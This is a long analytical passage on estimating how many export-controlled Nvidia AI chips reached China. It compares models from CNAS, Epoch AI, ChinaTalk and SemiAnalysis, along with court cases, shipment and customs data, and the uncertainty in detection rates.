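A contract also doesn't show when the chips crossed the border. The A100 has needed a licence for China since October 2022, but an A100 sold in 2025 could have entered the country before then and been stored or used in another data centre. An A800 is even weaker evidence of a breach, because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market and could sell it there until the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. A B200 must have entered after both sets of controls, because it was released later.

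Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, while the indictment against Supermicro's employees concerns thousands. C4ADS says it almost certainly missed other chips, and restricted chips often appear in large orders covering many products.

Public procurement records also can't measure the whole market, because universities have to publish many of their purchases but private internet companies, which run much larger data centres, generally do not. Multiplying the 56 chips by the number of Chinese universities, or by the number of half-years since 2022, would still leave out those companies. The contracts are more useful as proof that sellers were still offering restricted chips to ordinary institutions years after the ban.

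### What sellers advertise

Chinese dealers advertise restricted chips fairly openly because selling them inside China is legal. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were active on online marketplaces, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell such chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

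The number of advertisements is a poor measure of the number of chips. A dealer can post a listing without owning any stock and look for a supplier only when a customer calls. If five dealers each advertise the same 200 chips, someone adding up the listings will count 1,000. A seller may also run several stores, or take deposits for chips that do not exist. The two newspapers' lists probably overlap, so adding them would not give 170 separate sellers.

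Market listings can miss sales, because a dealer with regular customers has little need to advertise and a company that arranges its own imports has no reason to. Reporters can learn more by interviewing sellers, reading sales contracts and obtaining photographs of the chips. This gives them better evidence that particular chips existed, but they still learn little about dealers who refuse to talk.

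In July 2025, the Financial Times used such evidence to estimate that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips between April and July, while the United States was also restricting the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of that total.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, assuming that 55% were B200s. That implies an average resale price of about $42,000 per chip. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply $31,000 per chip. Using that lower price would give about 32,000 chips, a third more, because the $1 billion includes the dealers' markup.

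The estimate is good evidence that a large black market existed in those months, but multiplying it by four to estimate a year's sales would be risky. The H20 restrictions had removed the best lawful alternative, which should have pushed buyers towards smuggled chips. When the United States lifted them in July, demand for smuggled chips initially seemed to fall. Some of the chips sold from April to July may also have entered China earlier.

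### Linking firms through shipment records

Records of individual shipments can sometimes show the route that dealers' stock took. A sea carrier issues a bill of lading when it accepts cargo, and an airline issues an air waybill. Both normally name the sender and the receiver and describe the goods. Customs declarations add a product code and a value. Published trade statistics combine the declarations and remove the firms' names, but in some countries researchers can buy the individual records from data companies.

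Suppose an import record shows that a company in India received 16 processors of a certain model from Taiwan on 3 March, and an export record shows the same company sending 16 processors of that model to a trading firm in Hong Kong on 20 March. The matching model and quantity, and the close dates, suggest these are the same goods. Company registers may also show that the two firms share a director or an address. The match would be much weaker if the Indian company handled hundreds of these processors every week. Serial numbers could show whether the goods are the same, but shipment records seldom include them.

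C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted processors through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight AI chips. C4ADS also used corporate records to examine Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties can justify an inspection but are not evidence that any chips moved.

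Many governments keep these shipment records confidential, and others release only part of them. The United States, for example, releases manifests for sea cargo but not for air cargo, and AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air. A sale between two companies in Malaysia leaves no international shipment record. A search for chip names will miss shipments described only as "servers", and if the named receiver is a freight company, the real buyer stays unknown.

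Researchers tracing AI chips often lose track of them in Hong Kong, where the last available record may name only a trading company. They have nothing comparable to the Russian import records that Egorov and colleagues used, and mostly see only the parts of a chip's route that pass through hubs with accessible records.

### Which schemes come to light

Large schemes are easier to notice. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order, big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Someone who buys ten chips from a dealer is unlikely to attract the same attention.

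This bias can distort the apparent structure of the trade as well as its size. Suppose ten large schemes move 5,000 chips each and 1,000 small ones move 50 each, so each group supplies 50,000 chips. If authorities discover half of the large schemes and 2% of the small ones, they will know of 25,000 chips from large schemes and 1,000 from small ones. Large schemes will seem to supply 96% of the smuggled chips, although they supply only half.

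Careless smugglers are more likely to appear in court, so the methods in court records may not be typical. Much of the evidence that Gerut describes, for example, consists of messages that the accused allegedly sent each other. But catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks investigators detect a larger share of chip diversion than of some other illicit trade.

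News coverage also affects the sample. Attention to Megaspeed increased sharply in November 2026, after the disclosure of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former managing director. The US investigation had by then been running for two years. Other companies may be under similar scrutiny but stay out of the news because they have had no scandal.

Prosecutions lag far behind shipments. The servers that the Supermicro indictment expressly places in China allegedly arrived in April and May 2025, about ten months before prosecutors announced the charges. In the case of the failed orders, the arrests came almost two and a half years after the first order. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years, so current investigations may not produce charges for several more years. Seizures become public much faster, with Malaysian customs announcing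 its finds after 21 and 13 days.

Court records will therefore understate smuggling in recent years. A later rise in cases could also reflect more investigators. The US administration has requested 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double its export-control workforce. Charges could then double even if the amount of smuggling stayed the same.

Sources that cover the same period may count the same chips. Epoch AI keeps its list of diversion from lawful supply separate from its list of resale in China for this reason. Three brokers, who together account for about 9,200 chips, appear in both. Similarly, a processor in one of C4ADS's shipments could later appear in a university contract.

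The biggest possible overlap is between the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times estimate. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 would have sold there for between $765 million and $1.02 billion, at Epoch AI's markup of one and a half to two times the original price. On value alone, they could account for most or all of the $1 billion in black-market sales estimated by the Financial Times. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro repeatedly, but it also found servers from Dell and Asus, so the overlap is probably not complete. Nobody outside the investigations can measure the overlap without serial numbers or sales records.

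## Estimating the total number of smuggled AI chips

Known cases cover only part of the smuggling, so any total has to include chips that nobody has discovered. Analysts estimate it in two ways. One starts with the chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains:

*total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate*

The detection rate is the share of all diverted chips that comes to public notice. If journalists and investigators have found 50,000 smuggled chips, and that is a quarter of the trade, the total is 200,000. The other way starts with the black market inside China:

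*total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that goes through sellers*

Because nobody knows these inputs precisely, analysts give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

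### Counting sellers

By October 2023, few large cases had come to light. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year. They also estimated that smugglers could obtain 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000, if the smugglers made a serious effort and governments took no new countermeasures. In one of the two schemes they considered, many shell companies would place small orders with distributors and might obtain about 1,500 chips. In the other, a few real cloud companies would buy in bulk as a front and might divert about 14,000.

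Reporters later described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, which made those medians look far too low. Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper kept the two schemes but based their sizes on the new reports. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 17,000 to 780,000.

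Most of that estimate comes from small sellers. CNAS assumed between 38 and 150 of them were active, about half to double the 70 the Wall Street Journal found. It assumed the average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

A lognormal quantity is as likely to be twice its median as half of it, so its median is the square root of its lower limit times its upper limit. If both ranges are treated as lognormal, the medians are √(38 × 150) ≈ 75 sellers and √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in total. If the limits on sales per seller form a 95% interval, the same method gives a 90% interval for the total of about 19,000 to 745,000. These results are close to those of the full model.

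Nearly all the uncertainty comes from sales per seller. Even if CNAS had known the exact number of sellers, the interval would have narrowed only to about 21,000–650,000 chips.

The news reports that CNAS collected suggest average sales of only about 200 chips per seller a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips, about a ninth of the published median of 140,000. CNAS treats this average as the bottom of its range because the reports also mention much larger orders, and because big, professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. That is reasonable, since a few big sellers can supply most of a market, but it makes the median depend heavily on sales that nobody has reported.

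A CNAS search of three Chinese online platforms offers some support for a higher figure. It found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or just under 100,000 chips. But most listings gave no quantity and may have differed from those that did, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips. A year's sales could also be several times higher than the stock on one date if sellers restocked often.

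For the second scheme, CNAS assumed that between one and ten cloud companies each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 chips. But CNAS assigned only a 20% chance that this scheme operated alongside the small sellers, and a 75% chance that the small sellers operated alone. It left the remaining 5% for the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

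In hindsight, 20% looks low. The two largest alleged cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, both involve bulk orders by companies in South-East Asia. But some of those shipments date from 2025, and large schemes probably make up a smaller share of all smuggling than of known cases.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI's model, published in April 2026, covers chips that smugglers physically moved to China through the end of 2025. It averages two estimates, one based on alleged diversion and the other on resale in China. The two should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to leave lawful supply and reach a user.

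The diversion estimate starts with about 282,000 H100e of alleged or missing chips. Epoch AI discounts each case for the chance that some of its chips never reached China. It discounts again for inaccurate reporting, keeping 80% at the median (90% interval 61–94%), and then divides the result by a detection rate of about 25%.

Using the middle of each range shows how this works:

| Step | H100e |
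|---|---|
| Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 55,500 |
| All other cases, in full | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 191,500 |
| After the 80% reporting discount | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 24.5% | 625,000 |

Without the discounts for Supermicro and Megaspeed, the total would be about 920,000 H100e. Removing the reporting discount as well would raise it to 1.15 million. The case-by-case discounts therefore lower the total by almost 300,000 H100e.

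The published median for this side is even lower, at about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. With the same reporting discount and detection rate, that median implies a subtotal of about 162,000. The subtotal would be that low if a typical run of the simulation counted only about a quarter of Megaspeed's missing chips, or if Epoch AI also discounted the smaller cases. The second explanation seems likely because Epoch AI describes uncertainty about every case.

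Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies mistakes about individual cases. Each H100e on the list adds about 3.3 to the total (0.8 ÷ 0.245), so counting all of Megaspeed's missing chips instead of none adds 362,000. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses, but that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

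The formula's estimate also rises too much after a new case if the detection rate stays fixed. Suppose investigators have found 50,000 chips out of a true total of 200,000, and then uncover a scheme that moved another 50,000 of them. The true total is still 200,000, but dividing 100,000 by the old rate of 25% gives 400,000. Analysts should raise the detection rate when investigators uncover past smuggling, though by how much depends on whether they already expected that kind of scheme.

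Epoch AI based its median partly on estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's numbers are consistent with a lognormal distribution, which would have a median of √(10 × 60), or about 24.5%. Limits of 10% and 80% would instead give a median of about 28%. The model therefore probably used 60% as its upper limit, and the 80% in the main text is probably a mistake or left over from another version.

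### From the black market to a total

The resale estimate follows CNAS's approach. For 2024, Epoch AI uses the same range as CNAS, 38 to 150 sellers. Fewer reports counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens the range for that year to 20 to 200. Annual sales per seller have a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips in normal times. For April to July 2025, when the United States was restricting the H20, the model includes a 1% chance that a seller's sales exceed 40,000 chips a year, to allow for dealers the size of Gate of the Era.

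Some companies smuggle chips for their own use and never buy from a dealer. Epoch AI's median assumption is that dealers and brokers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval from 57% to 96%. Dividing the earlier figure of 118,000 chips by 0.82 gives a total of 144,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

The model's result also depends on how much sales differ between sellers. CNAS drew one average sales figure in each run and applied it to all sellers. A high draw therefore raised every seller's sales at once, which produced a very wide range of totals across runs. Drawing sales separately for each seller would narrow that range, because high and low sellers would largely offset each other and the total would be close to the number of sellers times the mean.

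With these inputs, the median seller moves about 1,565 chips a year, but the mean is about 2,690 because a few sellers move thousands of chips. Seventy-five sellers at the mean would supply about 200,000 chips, or almost 250,000 after allowing for sales outside the market. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which all sellers share good and bad years but also differ individually, so its median for 2024 should be between 144,000 and 250,000, even though its figures for sellers and sales are nearly the same as CNAS's.

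For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper limit is high because the model multiplies two uncertain numbers, and some runs combine many sellers with very large sales.

### What happens when the two sides are averaged

Epoch AI combines the two sides by taking a weighted average of their draws, with more weight on diversion because court documents give specific quantities. This gives a headline estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

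The interval for the average is narrower than either side's interval because an extreme draw on one side is usually averaged with an ordinary draw on the other. Suppose each side is equally likely to give 1, 2 or 6. Each side gives a 6 one time in three, but if the draws are independent, their average is 6 only one time in nine.

The same example shows why the combined median is so high. Each side has a median of 2, but the average of two draws has a median of 3.5 because a single 6 is enough to raise the average. In Epoch AI's model, a weighted average of the two medians would be about 600,000 H100e if diversion had 60% of the weight. The remaining 60,000 H100e in the headline figure comes from averaging skewed distributions, not from additional chips.

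Treating the errors on the two sides as independent reproduces the published result almost exactly. The table below assumes that both sides are lognormal and that diversion has 60% of the weight:

| How the two sides combine | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average, independent errors | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| Average, correlation of 0.5 | 630,000 | 230,000–1.7 million |
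| Average, errors always move together | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
| Each draw comes from one side only | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |

The last row suits someone who thinks one of the two models is right but doesn't know which. Disagreement between the models widens the range in that row instead of cancelling out.

Treating the diversion and resale estimates as independent is partly justified. The biggest unknown is the detection rate in the diversion estimate and sales per seller in the resale estimate, and if Epoch AI has overestimated one of these, it has not necessarily overestimated the other.

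The diversion and resale estimates share some evidence. Three brokers appear on both case lists, but they account for only about 3% of the alleged computing power on the diversion side. The possible overlap between the Supermicro allegations and the Financial Times' black-market report matters more. The allegations add directly to the diversion estimate, while the report raises the limit on sales per seller in the resale estimate. If both involve the same servers, a mistake about those servers pushes both estimates in the same direction.

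The two sides are also linked in less obvious ways. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle most smuggled chips partly because the known diversion cases all went through middlemen, so evidence from one side helps set an input on the other. Both sides also use assumptions about which chip models were smuggled to convert chip counts into H100e. If smugglers brought in fewer B200s than Epoch AI assumes, both totals are too high.

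A moderate correlation therefore seems more realistic than none. With a correlation of 0.5, the median hardly changes and the interval is about 230,000 to 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. In the calculation above, the chance of a total below 300,000 is about 6% with independent errors and 11% with a correlation of 0.5. Using the diversion side alone, it is about 20%.

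### The estimates side by side

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis for a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended CNAS's estimate to 2025. Its simulation, with 200,000 draws, gave a median of 312,000 H100e for that year. Epoch AI put the three estimates on a common basis, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) |
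| Chips, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The medians for the two years don't add up exactly to the median for both, because of the same skew that raises the median of an average. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e has a different problem. It adds 312,000 H100e to CNAS's 140,000 chips, counting each of those chips as a full H100. Epoch AI's conversion counts the 2024 chips as only 103,000 H100e because many were older A100s, which would make the simple sum 415,000.

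The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates assume different mixes of smuggled chip models. For 2024, dividing total H100-equivalents (H100e) by the number of chips gives an average of 0.76 H100e per chip in CNAS's estimate and 0.94 in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%.

For 2025, the average smuggled chip equals 1.44 H100s in ChinaTalk's estimate and 1.71 in Epoch AI's, which assumed a roughly even split between H100s and the newer B200s and B300s. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, ChinaTalk's average corresponds to about 30% B200s. There is a good case for Epoch AI's higher share of newer chips, because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both allegedly involved many B200s. But that evidence comes mostly from large schemes, and small dealers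 may have sold more of the older chips.

Epoch AI's H100e estimate for 2025 is 54% above ChinaTalk's, and chip mix explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI counts 30% more chips, and its average chip is equivalent to 19% more H100s. For 2024, the number of chips and the mix each raise Epoch AI's estimate by about 24% relative to ChinaTalk's.

Epoch AI wrongly dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, probably meaning April 2026. The analysis discusses charges that prosecutors announced in March 2026 against people linked to Supermicro, and Epoch AI cited it on 29 April 2026, so it must have appeared between those dates.

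Before the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 was 240,000 H100e. The charges led it to raise its lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%. A 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000 looks too narrow when one case can change the median that much, especially since CNAS's upper limit for 2024 was about 45 times its lower one.

ChinaTalk's interval for the two-year total has the opposite fault. It runs from about 193,500 to 1,345,000, which are the sums of the yearly limits (17,500 + 176,000 and 780,000 + 565,000). Adding the limits would be correct only if an unusually low figure in one year always came with an unusually low figure in the other. If the errors were at least partly independent, they would sometimes offset each other, and the interval for the total would be narrower.

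The three estimates overlap a good deal, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk used CNAS's result for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, for comments on its report. If sellers each sold about 200 chips a year, as the average in news reports suggests, all three estimates would be too high for the same reason.

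ChinaTalk independently checked its estimate of the total computing power available to China, but not the smuggled portion. It put the total at 2.8 million H100e, counting lawful imports, smuggling, domestic production and remote use. A colleague separately estimated the total from the computing needs of Chinese AI models and reached almost the same number. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the range as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. This agreement is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because smuggled chips make up only about 16% of the total. Doubling them would raise the total to 3.3 million, well within ChinaTalk's 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

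### Newer and higher figures

Epoch AI's total stops at the end of 2025, but smuggling continued into 2026. The largest new estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. The figure excludes models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the controls.

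The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts could run depends on the type of chip and on whether the figure includes cooling. If a server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 860,000 B200s, or 2.1 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and other equipment that adds 30% to the servers' consumption, the range falls to roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million H100e. The count in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* corresponds to one kilowatt per chip.

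These figures are higher than Epoch AI's median but do not necessarily contradict it. If smuggling had continued in 2026 at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, another ten months would have added 400,000 H100e and brought the total to about 1.06 million.

Unlike the other estimates, SemiAnalysis's compares the chips leaving the supply chain with those that data centres outside China report having installed (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). This applies the subtraction used in a hub's accounts to the whole world. The method avoids guessing a detection rate, but a small percentage error in the worldwide count can cause a large error in the estimate. Epoch AI's data put the world's stock at about 20 million H100e, so missing 5% of the installed chips would create a false surplus of 1 million H100e. SemiAnalysis also draws on private sources, which makes its total hard for outsiders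 to check.

Nanos and colleagues support their figure with public trade data, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The ratio is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the origin rule alone can produce such a gap. Prices are more informative. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. The earlier Malaysian data could not show whether the servers contained AI chips, but these prices suggest that many did.

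They put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. Some of this trade could be lawful. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale in December 2025. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $1.2 billion, roughly a tenth of the total. Even if all the remaining servers were smuggled, they would need only about 350 megawatts, less than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues believe that most restricted chips reach China through other routes, with re-exports from the United States the largest source.

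The Information reported, citing two people who know her, that Megaspeed's former managing director helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald, who summarizes the report, notes that the overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases is unclear. If there were no overlap, these chips alone would equal about half of Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. A total near the bottom of Epoch's range would then be hard to defend, unless many of the chips arrived in 2026. But because the sources are unnamed, the figure is weaker evidence than the quantities in an indictment.

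Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is not far from Epoch AI's estimate when measured against the company's worldwide sales. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power, while ChinaTalk's medians put the share at slightly more than half.

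## Why the estimates stay uncertain

Customs records and models built on known cases measure the same smuggling in separate ways, so each can be used to check the other. Juniewicz found that China recorded about $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports. The models' totals are in chips, so comparing them with the customs gap requires a price per chip.

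### Turning the Malaysian gap into chips

Epoch AI's case list implies several prices, some charged by manufacturers and some by smugglers.

| Source of the price | Price per chip | Chips in $3.2 billion | H100e in $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia: H100s at the manufacturer's price | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Supermicro: half B200s, at the manufacturer's price | $31,000 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
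| Financial Times: 55% B200s, at black-market prices | $42,000 | 77,000 | 141,000 |
| A broker's $120 million order: counted as H100s, at the resale price | $50,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

At manufacturers' prices, the gap equals roughly 100,000 to 130,000 chips, or 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. Using the Supermicro price gives fewer chips but more computing power. Judging from the first two rows, a B200 costs about 1.5 times as much as an H100 and supplies 2.5 times the computing power.

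The right price depends on what the Chinese importers declared. If they declared what they had paid a smuggler, the $3.2 billion bought far fewer chips. Epoch AI has price data for two brokers, whose customers paid about 1.3 and 2.1 times the manufacturer's price.

Any ordinary servers in the data would lower the figures further. If they made up half of the $3.2 billion, every number in the last two columns would halve, and the lowest would fall to 32,000 chips. The conversion could also be too low, because some of the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia did record may have contained controlled chips.

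### Comparing it with the modelled totals

Epoch AI's model gives a median of 466,000 chips for the same two years, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The Malaysian gap of 100,000 to 130,000 chips is about a quarter of that median. The figures are compatible because the gap covers only one route, while the model covers all of them.

But the two estimates could hardly have conflicted. A Malaysian figure of 115,000 chips would imply a total of about 210,000 if Malaysia carried 55% of all smuggled chips, and just over a million if it carried 11%. Any share in between puts the total inside Epoch AI's interval, and nobody has measured the share. A small gap can't refute the model, because the remaining chips could have taken other routes. A large gap could, but at $31,000 a chip it would have to exceed about $6.6 billion to rule out even the bottom of the interval.

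A comparison limited to Malaysia is slightly more informative. Epoch AI's list includes about $1.7 billion of chips missing at Megaspeed and $250 million at Aperia, and both cases involve Malaysia. The two amounts together equal about 60% of the $3.2 billion gap, or 34% if only half of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If the public knows of just 25% of the diversion through Malaysia, as Epoch AI assumes for diversion in general, the true flow would be between $4.4 billion and $7.8 billion, well above the gap.

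Several explanations could reconcile these numbers. Investigators may have found more than a quarter of the diversion on this route, which is plausible given how much attention Malaysia has received. Fewer of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China, or some may have travelled through Indonesia, where the company also reportedly supplied data centres. Much of the flow may also be missing from Chinese server imports as well, because it was declared as another product. The Malaysian seizures make this last explanation quite credible, since The Straits Times reports that the 72 servers found in June 2026 were labelled "computer components".

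### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, only one input changes at a time, and the others stay at the middle of their ranges. The diversion rows start from the 625,000 H100e calculated earlier for 2024 and 2025 combined. The resale rows start from the 144,000 chips calculated for 2024. Most of the ranges are Epoch AI's 90% intervals. The range for the share that reached China runs from Epoch AI's lowest assumption to its highest. The range for the chip mix runs from the share of B200s implied by ChinaTalk's estimate to Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed.

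| Input | Values tried | Resulting total | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales per seller (resale) | 283 to 8,650 chips a year | 26,000–800,000 chips | 31 |
| Detection rate (diversion) | 80% to 10% | 190,000–1.5 million H100e | 8 |
| Number of sellers (resale) | 38 to 150 | 72,000–290,000 chips | 3.9 |
| Share of Supermicro's and Megaspeed's chips that reached China (diversion) | Half and none, to all of both | 330,000–920,000 H100e | 2.8 |
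| Share of smuggled chips that dealers handle (resale) | 96% to 57% | 123,000–207,000 chips | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of the reports (diversion) | 61% to 94% | 480,000–730,000 H100e | 1.5 |
| B200s at Supermicro and Megaspeed (diversion) | 30% to 80% | 500,000–710,000 H100e | 1.4 |

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate far more than any other input. Moving it from 10% to 80% changes the total eightfold, or sixfold with the upper limit of 60% in Epoch AI's footnote. If the inputs are roughly lognormal and independent, learning that the rate was exactly 24.5% would shrink the estimate's 90% interval from 180,000–1.6 million H100e to about 280,000–1 million. Learning every input except the detection rate would still leave an interval of about 220,000–1.3 million.

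The 31-fold effect of sales per seller overstates the uncertainty because it assumes that all sellers have good and bad years together, which is only partly true in Epoch AI's model. When all the model's inputs vary, the resale estimate spans a factor of ten, and the diversion estimate spans a factor of nine. The two estimates are therefore about equally uncertain, each mainly because of one number that nobody has observed.

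Averaging the diversion and resale estimates dampens the effect of a change in either. If the resale estimate stays at its median and diversion has 60% of the weight, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the average of the two medians from about 380,000 to 1.06 million H100e, a little less than threefold. This is a reason to use both estimates, but it also means the headline figure can look stable when one of them is badly wrong.

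### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers these closer comparisons for chip smuggling than drug smuggling, because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud.

Diverting servers in bulk usually takes companies, invoices, bank transfers and false statements about the customer, all of which leave records that investigators can search later. This makes past shipments much easier to reconstruct than a drug smuggler's.

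Tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to learn how much their ordinary checks miss. American officials cannot inspect a random sample of Chinese data centres, and China has little reason to help them. Corporate fraud also has victims, such as shareholders, who lose money and sue, whereas the buyer and seller of a smuggled server are both satisfied and have little reason to report it.

Timing also differs, because estimates for fraud may include cases that took many years to surface, while Epoch AI's list stops in April 2026 and covers shipments as recent as December 2025. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors filed charges in August 2025 over alleged exports that had begun in October 2022. It also describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian business accused of routing more than $300 million worth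 of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. That case is not on Epoch AI's list. Any of its shipments from 2024 or 2025 were still undetected when the list came out, so the detection rate at that point was lower than it will eventually be.

The size of the schemes has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of large and small schemes, investigators found 2.5% of the schemes but 26% of the chips. Epoch AI needs the share of chips found. If the 33% it cites for corporate fraud is a share of companies, the equivalent share by value could be considerably higher.

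These differences don't point clearly in one direction, so 25% is a reasonable guess, but 15% or 40% could be reasonable too. With the other inputs at their middle values, 15% gives about 1.02 million H100e and 40% gives about 380,000.

### Why more studies have not narrowed the range

Averaging the chip smuggling estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI does little to reduce the uncertainty, because the studies share their assumptions about sellers and all rely on a few newspaper investigations. Averaging three studies with equally large, independent errors reduces the margin of error by about 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%, and the chip smuggling studies are much closer to this case.

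The same press figures also appear in work that uses other methods. C4ADS searched trade and procurement records, but its figure of $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports comes from Bloomberg and the New York Times. Rajaraman and colleagues, who are engineers, cite an estimate of $1 billion in chips reaching restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, which matches the Financial Times figure. A number that appears in several sources may therefore rest on a single newspaper's estimate.

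Analysts also cannot check their models against a known answer, because no year has an audited total for smuggling. They therefore cannot test whether nine out of ten of their 90% intervals contain the true total, as they should, and an overconfident model can stay in use indefinitely. New cases provide a partial test, since a single scheme larger than the estimated total would refute the estimate, but small estimates are much easier to refute this way than large ones.

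Smugglers also change routes when one becomes dangerous. Malaysia began requiring export permits in July 2025, which gave smugglers a reason to use another country or product code. Cutting off a buyer may have limited effect too. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed was reportedly also supplied by Aivres, a server company.

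When smugglers change routes, old measurements become less useful. Even if researchers established that 40% of smuggled chips passed through Malaysia in 2024, the share could be very different in 2026. The detection rate also changes, because investigators need time to discover a new route.

### Nvidia's denial

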